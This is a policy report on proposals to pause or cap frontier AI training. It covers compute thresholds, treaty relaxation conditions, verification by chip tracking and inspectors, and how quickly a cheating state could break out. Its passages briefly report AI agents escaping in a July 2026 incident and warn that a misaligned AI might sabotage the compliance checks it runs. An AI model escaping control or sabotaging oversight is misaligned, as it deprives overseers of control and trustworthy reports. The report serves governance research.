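
| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
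| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | Developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with penalties, but a company that values its lead highly enough can pay the fine and keep training. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because the same people would apply the same tests to every developer. If each company chose its own auditor, one that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

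Alaga and Schuett do not define how dangerous a model has to be before it fails, or which other models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it is easy to agree when "sufficiently" is undefined. A vague definition of similarity would be just as damaging, because a rival could keep training by arguing that its model works differently.

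The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would have been a hard case for the scheme. If the agents' escape had counted as a failed test, OpenAI would have paused and its rivals would have had to decide whether their own agents were similar. In fact, no agreement obliged any of them to act. The incident also supports Alaga and Schuett's warning that testers who try to draw out dangerous behaviour may cause the harm they are looking for.

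### A standing ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, do not wait for a failed test. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a catastrophically dangerous model, so their draft treaty sets a low limit that applies from the start. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules:

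- *Above 10²⁴ FLOP,* nobody may train a model.
- *Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP,* a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before it begins. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and an international technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying behaviour.
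- *Below 10²² FLOP,* developers need no approval. A run of that size would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.
- *Models that already exist* may receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

These limits are well below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. People could continue to use those models, and the technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

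The draft also restricts research, which is its most contentious part. The restrictions cover work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here because developers who could not use more compute would put their effort into better algorithms. As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it.

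A dangerous idea in machine learning is harder to recognise than a nuclear secret. The draft restricts work on training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence, but researchers often learn how much a method helps only by trying it. The technical body would have to settle many such cases, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI and could give governments powers they might abuse. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse on both counts. Readers who think catastrophe is much less likely than they do have little reason to accept that trade.

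### A halt ordered by safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that combines a compute threshold with a judgement about each model. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and update it. They would audit any model that crossed it at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Development could continue unless the institutes found the risk unacceptable, in which case the signatory states would have to make sure that it paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would have to include the United States and China.

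This design forbids less than the draft by Scher and colleagues, since a developer could train a model of any size as long as the institutes were satisfied. It therefore depends heavily on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves say cannot certify a model as safe. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but they require a pause when the institutes determine that it does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. This leaves unclear what happens when the institutes are unsure, which could be the usual result with evaluations in their present state.

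It is also unclear how far a halt would extend. The Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind the treaty, describes it as a proposal to "pause AI" when the institutes find the risks unacceptable, but the paper's recommendation requires a pause only in the development of the model in question. On that reading, an American institute that stopped an American model would leave Chinese developers free to continue with theirs. Security rules might also prevent institutes from fully testing foreign models, so each country would largely be judging its own. An institute that expected its foreign counterpart to be lenient would be under pressure to be lenient too. Alaga and Schuett's third step, which extends the pause to similar models elsewhere, would help close this gap.

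### How a fixed cap loses its force

All three designs need revision as the technology improves, but a compute cap becomes outdated fastest because more efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement has historically fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that trend continued and the cap stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, then after two years a training run at the cap would produce a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

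The rate of algorithmic improvement is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study estimating that algorithms become roughly two to six times as efficient each year. At the sixfold rate, a training run at the cap after two years would match one that used 36 times as much compute at the start. To hold capability steady over those two years, the authorities would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the threefold rate, or about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP at the sixfold rate.

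Smaller runs become more powerful too. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a developer carry out a run of just under 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Such a run would match one at the original cap after about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Inspectors would then have to watch clusters of a few chips as closely as they had once watched data centres. Progress can also come in jumps, which would leave the authorities less time to react. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

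A fixed cap on compute would still slow AI down considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this increases effective compute about fifteenfold a year. Under the cap, only the threefold gain from efficiency would remain. Because a cap on compute alone would slow progress without stopping it, Scher and colleagues also include limits on research.

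The cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that pretraining became about 3,360 times as efficient over roughly a decade. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run account for a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining changes account for a factor of only about 2.6, or about 9% a year. If the cap stopped all the scale-dependent gains and the rest continued at that pace, a run at the cap after two years would match one that used about 1.2 times as much compute at the start of the pause, instead of nine or 36 times as much.

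That is the most favourable case for a cap. The estimate depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the baseline, and it leaves out post-training, where developers could redirect effort. AI agents that take over part of the research could also push the rate above its historical trend. Treaty drafters could not safely assume either 1.2 or 36, so the agreement needs a quick way to change its thresholds. Some proposals have governments review the threshold once a year, while others call for a review every couple of months. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

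### Conditions for lifting the limits

Lowering a cap keeps a pause effective, and raising it ends the pause. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should have to happen before the cap is raised. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement to cap compute, and that some less capable states have not. He calls any condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and any condition for permanently ending the agreement a termination condition.

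Finke examined past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. He therefore grades possible conditions for ending a pause himself, using four criteria: accuracy (how well the condition tracks the real risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when it has been met), sovereignty (how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind) and precedent (how well similar conditions have worked before).

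| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed expiry | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
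| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has no connection to whether AI has become safer. If developers expect the limits to lapse, they can spend the final months preparing for a burst of training, and supporters and opponents of the pause know when to lobby. An absence of accidents is better evidence of safety, although somebody who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an accident. A good record with restricted models also would not show that stronger ones were safe.

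Finke rates only progress in preparedness high for accuracy, and he includes in it both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is hard to decide how much progress is enough. One possible test would require a capable model to withstand a long attack by well-paid testers. In the research he bases this test on, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none of them made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The same system could therefore have passed or failed the test, depending on who attacked it.

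The signatories could instead appoint a council of experts and raise the cap when the council approved. They might ask it whether continued limits would substantially reduce the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, or they might give it a list of technical problems that researchers have to solve first. Governments may not accept the council's answer to the broader question about extinction, because one government may worry most about unemployment and another about rogue AI. A government that expects the council to overrule it is less likely to sign.

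Finke recommends a five-year agreement that combines several of these conditions. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The signatories would then have to agree to those conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

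The five-year limit in Finke's plan makes the agreement easier to sign but favors a government that wants to resume training. An extension needs agreement, so that government can refuse both the proposed conditions and the extra two years and let the pause end. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Its limits stay in place until the United States and China both agree to relax them, so either government can prolong the pause. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for years of success in making AI systems safe, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

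### Four months' notice and the outsider's data centre

Finke derives the notice period from the case of a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to train again before that state overtakes them. The fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build, and the fastest one planned at a gigawatt of power is due to take 12. A signatory that gives four months' notice when building begins will therefore be free to train again by the time even the fastest builder has finished.

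If the signatories discover the site two months after work has begun, the outsider can train for two months before they are allowed to respond. If the site holds 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, 200 times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If construction took 12 months, however, the signatories could watch for eight months before deciding whether to give notice.

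A lower cap would protect better against dangerous models, but it would also give the signatories less warning that an outsider was preparing to exceed it. Finke assumes that reaching the cap takes a large data centre. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 of the same chips could reach it in about 29 days, and an outsider could install them in an existing building. He acknowledges that the notice period would need to change if the smallest restricted facility became quicker to build.

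Short notice also creates a risk inside the agreement. A signatory that wants to leave for its own reasons can claim extraordinary circumstances, as states have done under earlier treaties, and the others then have only four months to prepare. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice and oblige the departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters. They intend to stop an outsider from developing frontier AI through export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. If the signatories instead meant to outrun the outsider in Finke's case, 12 months would be far too slow. Finke chose his shorter period because he assumed the signatories might have no reliable way to stop an outsider. If no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

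## How compliance could be checked

A state that accepts a cap on training needs to know where its rival's AI chips are, what those chips are doing, and whether the rival has another, undeclared project. These are separate problems, because inspectors could monitor every declared data centre perfectly and still miss an undeclared one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods for checking compliance and estimates how long each would take to prepare. It assumes that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and it aims for checks strong enough to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Most of the methods still needed years of development in 2024. The paper also found that access can often replace technology, since an inspector who is allowed to read the code running on a chip doesn't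 need a device that infers what the chip is doing. Aaron Scher also led the work on the draft treaty with a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Where the chips are

In the simplest method, each government keeps a register of the data centres that hold AI chips, counts the chips and updates the register whenever chips change hands. Inspectors then visit, check the identification numbers of a random sample of chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart thought that registers and counts could be ready within a year, and jointly monitored gates and fences within two years.

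Sampling works well at a single site. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. Each random check has a 1% chance of landing on a missing chip, so 300 checks would expose the shortfall with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But sampling from the register cannot detect chips that were never declared.

Inspectors can trace AI chips forwards from the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register, identity checks on buyers and a chain of custody that follows each chip from production to data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so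 few suppliers, tracking new chips is much easier than finding the millions that companies have already bought.

Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to four years away. The chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and they doubt that existing chips could protect that key from a determined government. A quicker option is to find existing chips and enclose each one with a small, mutually trusted processor in a tamper-proof box. They estimate one to two years for development and another for production and fitting.

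### What the chips are doing

Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, so an inspector can't easily tell from a chip's activity which one it is running. Most proposals therefore rely on compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and tries to show that the remaining chip-time is too little for a forbidden run.

Inspectors can test the log by re-running parts of the training it records. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors pick some segments at random, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same results. This takes far less compute than the original run, and in principle the trusted data centre could report only whether the log was accurate. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take one to five years to be ready, largely because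 rivals do not yet have a data centre they both trust with their code.

Even an accurate log can leave some computation unaccounted for. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator reports as 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. That difference is five times the cap in the draft treaty. Inspectors would need a good estimate of how much repetition is normal before they could rule out a second run hidden in the difference.

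Some methods require less access to code. An inspector could read the code once, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record their power use and network traffic during that work as a baseline. Inspectors would then monitor only those readings and return if they drifted from the baseline. Scher and Thiergart thought this feasible within two years but were unsure how stable such baselines would be.

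They were more enthusiastic about limiting the connections between chips. Large training runs exchange huge amounts of data among thousands of chips, whereas answering users' questions needs only a small group. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and equipment without seeing any code, and the hardware already exists. The restriction would hamper some permitted work, such as generating video, and better training methods might make it obsolete. It also suits a high cap better than a low one, because at the speed worked out below, a single group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without any outside connection.

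If no other method gives enough assurance, the chips can be switched off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this, and has inspectors or approved instruments continually confirm that the chips are off. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supplements its visits to nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance. Switching chips off is the most reliable check available now, but also the most expensive, because it stops the permitted work too.

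A limit on automated research is harder to check because inspectors have to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think the best approach is to keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in a few closely guarded data centres and monitor those centres. This requires strong security against the developer's own staff, which could be years away.

### Whether undeclared projects exist

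Satellite images can reveal data centres without anyone's permission, mainly through their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. The figure rests on one analysis of public images, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips has no distinctive features visible from outside.

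Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a constant 10-megawatt load, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have them too. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the cap falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. They do not think inspectors could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it.

People may notice violations that satellites miss. Inspectors could interview researchers and engineers, and governments could offer whistleblowers asylum and secure channels for reaching inspectors. Scher and Thiergart thought both measures could begin within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests gathering financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals, but warns that AI research is probably harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips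 and little other physical infrastructure.

Violations are harder to hide when more people know about them. If each of 200 participants has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the probability that at least one will do so is about 87%. With 20 participants, it is only 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and the chances may not be independent, because fear or loyalty could lower everyone's willingness to report at once. Whistleblowing would probably become a weaker check if AI agents took over more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

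| Question | Method | What the inspected party must allow | Time to prepare, as Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Register and physical count | Visits to data centres | Under 1 year |
| Where are the chips? | Chips that report their location | New or modified hardware | 2–4 years |
| What are they doing? | Re-running sampled work | Use of code, data and saved models in a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
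| What are they doing? | Power and traffic compared with a baseline | Sensors and temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| What are they doing? | Limits on connections | Visits and cameras | Under 1 year |
| What are they doing? | Switching chips off | Visits or power readings | Under 1 year |
| Are there undeclared projects? | Satellite images | Nothing | Under 1 year |
| Are there undeclared projects? | Interviews and whistleblowers | Safe contact with staff | Under 1 year |

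### The arithmetic of a hidden run

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ a day. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take roughly 29,000 chip-days. A cheater could use many chips for a short time or a few chips for a long time.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
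| 100 | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | Under 1 hour | 29 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, since very large clusters waste more of their capacity. One month with 1,000 chips is realistic, and a chip count would struggle to rule it out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 1,000 are 0.005%. A count alone could rule out a one-month run only if it accounted for more than 99.995% of all the chips.

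Public knowledge falls far short of that. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It looked only for large sites, and located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A government with access to the manufacturers' sales records should do better than outside researchers, but it would have to reduce that number from about a million to about a thousand.

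A missing chip is dangerous only if someone can use it with others. Many of the million missing chips may be broken, idle or scattered among small owners, so the requirement is that no potential cheater controls about 1,000 unmonitored chips. A cheater with fewer could still succeed by training for longer. About 80 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 16 H100s would take about five years, which helps to explain why the draft treaty starts monitoring at clusters of 16. Developers can also increasingly spread one run across several sites, so the chips need not be in the same building.

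The same calculation applies inside a declared data centre. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 29,000 of them, or about 0.08%. If inspectors verified 99.9% of the site's activity, the unverified 0.1% would still be enough for such a run. Compute accounting is therefore a poor way to enforce the cap at the largest sites, and inspectors would have to rely on reading code, limiting connections or switching chips off.

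A higher cap is much easier to check. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At that level, a hidden site just large enough for satellites to find would need eight years to complete a prohibited run, and a chip count could miss tens of thousands of chips without much danger. However, developers could legally carry out a run more than 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A low cap is meant to prohibit dangerous models with a wide margin of safety, but it also prohibits runs that far smaller and less visible groups could carry out.

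Once inspectors track every new chip, any hidden stock can only shrink as chips wear out, but better algorithms could let the same chips train more capable models. How much that matters depends on how long a cheater's lead takes to become decisive, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models.

Several imperfect checks can make up for an incomplete count. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden run, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the penalty for cheating would have to be about 1.14 times as large as under perfect detection, compared with twice as large if only one of these methods were used. But the methods would rarely be fully independent, because a government that can silence its engineers may also be able to mislead inspectors in other ways.

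### Inspectors now or technology first

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that sceptics think a deal with China has to wait for better technology. They say governments will refuse any check that exposes their companies' secrets. They add that devices that could check compliance without exposing secrets exist only in early forms, and that a state could probably defeat them. They conclude that there can be no verified slowdown until engineers solve these problems, which may take years.

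Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, accept that the devices for checking compliance are immature but argue that nobody needs them. They propose whole-lab inspection instead. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies in each other's countries, with physical access to offices and data centres and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could see roughly what a company's head of security sees but could not change anything. Companies already record most of this information for their own purposes, so they could start by giving inspectors read-only accounts.

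Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips. To limit automated research, they could review the jobs using the most compute, restrict how long agents work unsupervised and measure how much compute goes to inference inside the company. To limit post-training, they could inspect the training material and permit only certain subjects, such as medicine or resistance to misuse. A treaty would still need to define which research is forbidden, but a loose definition is easier to apply by questioning researchers than by relying on sensors.

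The proposal is persuasive about known laboratories. A frontier training run involves many employees and leaves records throughout a company, so hiding one from resident inspectors would be hard. To find undeclared projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on auditing chip suppliers, with satellite images and electricity data as a backup. They expect this to give high confidence. That is reasonable for a project that rivals the largest ones, but far too optimistic for one that uses 1,000 chips for a month. Whole-lab inspection could therefore support an agreement to slow the leading companies well before anyone could verify the low cap in the draft treaty.

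*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues that has not been formally peer reviewed, describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they call the effectiveness of each one unclear. They expect that a state could get round the hardware layers until there has been substantial further research. Their long-term optimism applies only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out the smallest runs that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit.

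Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues for using technology to check compliance, but does not claim that the technology has to come first. Amodo, a hardware company with an obvious interest in the subject, wants the parties to agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, such as that certain chips are doing only inference or that the model doing an AI company's internal research has passed certain tests. The AI company would keep its weights, data and customer information private. Amodo would combine this technology with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence.

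By the second half of 2026, this work was being piloted. Amodo was building a system to re-run work from a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was operating a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the monitoring and published the results, including failures. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a system that works on one rack may not work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

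The two camps agree on more than it appears. Neither claims that the privacy-preserving devices are ready, and it is hard to deny that a person with full access could detect a large forbidden run. They disagree about whether governments would ever grant that access, which engineers cannot settle. One technical worry applies to both approaches. Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to use AI to read the enormous volume of company records, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system might sabotage the checks it was assigned. They also doubt that any method designed today would withstand superintelligent AI, which is a reason to begin verification before the systems become much more capable.

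### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Governments had reasons to refuse inspectors long before AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect them. But the rival also learns other things from an inspection. For example, an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

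In their model, state A monitors state B, which may secretly try to arm. An attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most A can offer B for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A had punished it. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

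With invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *k*, A needs at least a 44% chance of detecting a secret attempt that has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. If the chance of success rises to 15% and nothing else changes, A needs about a 76% chance of detecting it. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it rises when cheating works faster or brings a larger gain.

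The model also includes a security requirement, which limits how much openness B can allow. Monitoring must not tell A so much that A would do better to attack B, or to out-arm it, than to keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the least openness that reassures A is no more than the most that B can safely allow. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the model implies that some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

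Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow the regime. Between the wars, the powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles once they judged the risk to their other secrets to be mild. Because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, these are better evidence that the trade-off can block agreements than of how often it does. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book adds that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can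 make arms control possible.

Several features of AI worsen the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the limited capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian technology, and a forbidden training run can be all three. The evidence is also in the same place as the secrets, so inspectors could learn better training methods and take them home, which they can't do with the warheads they count. The country that is ahead in AI would give away more than it received and strengthen the rival it was trying to restrain.

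Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Staff move between companies, researchers share breakthroughs widely within their laboratories, and foreign intelligence services can hack in or recruit insiders. If they are right, inspections would expose little more, and the security requirement is easy to meet. But the argument gets weaker as companies improve their defences, as Anthropic says it did during its six-week delay, because a company that keeps spies out has more to lose by admitting inspectors.

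The trade-off is more severe for some methods than for others. A chip count or a power reading reveals little about how a model works, whereas access to code reveals nearly everything. Developers could also reduce the exposure in advance by building AI data centres away from military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Privacy-preserving devices would let a state become more transparent about its compliance without becoming equally transparent about everything else, so more governments could find an acceptable level of openness.

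### Checks between companies

Companies that want to pause together have fewer ways to check on each other than states do. They have no spy satellites, cannot compel a chip maker to open its sales records and cannot offer asylum to a rival's whistleblower. Their main tool is the embedded evaluator, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. An evaluator resembles a whole-lab inspector but works for an independent organisation instead of a rival government. That makes access less threatening if the company trusts the evaluator not to share its methods with competitors.

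How much an evaluator can confirm depends on the promise. An evaluator with access to records of large computing jobs could fairly easily confirm that Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run. Its 14-day wait before using a new model for certain research is harder to check, because the evaluator would have to know about every running copy of the model and what staff were using it for. For a promise tied to a capability threshold, the evaluator needs to be sure that the company uses the same model that was tested. A digital fingerprint of the weights and code can show that two copies are identical, although Scher and Thiergart thought it would take one to four years to make such comparisons secure. An evaluator might also learn from internal discussions whether a pause was voluntary or a response to an accident.

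An evaluator at Anthropic knows nothing about OpenAI, so a reciprocal promise requires evaluators with similar access at each company, and their findings have to reach the other companies. If a company can stop its evaluators from reporting a violation, the absence of a report is weak evidence that it has kept its promise. The separate auditors under the White House accord do not solve this problem, but Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would at least make the findings comparable.

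Imperfect evaluators can still be useful. In the assurance game with a threshold of two thirds, a company pauses only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be pausing. Suppose company A puts the chance that company B is pausing at 60%, and so keeps racing. B then admits evaluators who would detect and disclose a violation half the time and would never raise a false alarm. If they report nothing, A should raise its estimate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, and pause. If they would disclose only one violation in ten, A's estimate rises to just 62.5%, and it keeps racing. In this example, the evaluators must be able to detect and disclose more than one violation in four for their silence to persuade A to pause.

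Even with good access to a company, evaluators could miss training that a partner or subsidiary carries out elsewhere. They also cannot guarantee what the company will do next. A developer could spend a pause assembling chips and data to use when it ends, much as the Soviet Union evidently prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during a testing moratorium. Evaluators might notice such preparations, but they would have no violation to report unless the agreement restricted them.

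## How long a cheater would need

Detecting a violation helps the other parties only if they still have time to respond. A *breakout* is a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit, made to gain a lead before rivals can react. The *response window* is the time those rivals have to act before the lead becomes decisive. If the response window is eight months and inspectors take ten months to find a secret project, they find it too late and the agreement fails.

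### The American lead

There are several ways to measure the distance between two AI powers. The capability gap is how much better the leader's models are. The lag is how long ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now. A third measure, the catch-up time, is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped training. The response window is shorter than the catch-up time if the leader needs time to restart its own training.

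Estimates of the US lead over China mostly concern how far behind China is. Finke puts the lag at around seven months, citing Epoch AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan uses six months for an unnamed leader and follower. He takes the middle of the four-to-eight-month range in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. He also takes a catch-up time of about 12 months from the project.

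These figures describe different things, although they look consistent. Finke's is an estimate for existing models, which he assumes will hold in future, while Gan's are judgements about a scenario in which AI has begun to automate its own development. An estimate based on released models also misses those that companies keep for internal use. A six-month lag is also a bigger gap when progress is faster. In Gan's scenario, development speeds up so much that the last three months of an 18-month period bring as much progress as the first 15.

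### A follower that researches and copies

Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He sets these points at 0 and 1 on a scale of capability. Compute doubles every six months throughout. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles once a year.

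The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. With the notation slightly simplified, its monthly progress is

d*B*/d*t* = *a* · exp(γ*t*) · φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ · max(*L* − *B*, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research and the second is diffusion. The symbols mean:

- *t* is the time in months, and d*B*/d*t* is the follower's progress per month.
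- *L* and *B* are the capabilities of the leader and the follower. At the start *L* is 0 and *B* is about −0.058.
- *a* is the speed of the follower's own research at the start if its models were at level 0, about 0.0016 a month.
- γ is the growth rate of the follower's research capacity, and exp(γ*t*) is the resulting exponential growth, which doubles capacity every 12 months.
- φ(*B*)/φ(0) is how productive research is with models at level *B*, compared with level 0. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1, because better models help more with research.
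- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6%.
- "max" sets diffusion to zero once the follower has passed the leader and has nothing left to copy.

Suppose the leader stops at level 0. At first, the follower's own research adds about 0.0014 a month and diffusion adds about 0.0062, so 81% of its progress comes from the leader. By the time the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.0031. The follower slows as it runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lag.

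If the follower's own research continued at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. Nobody has measured this share directly.

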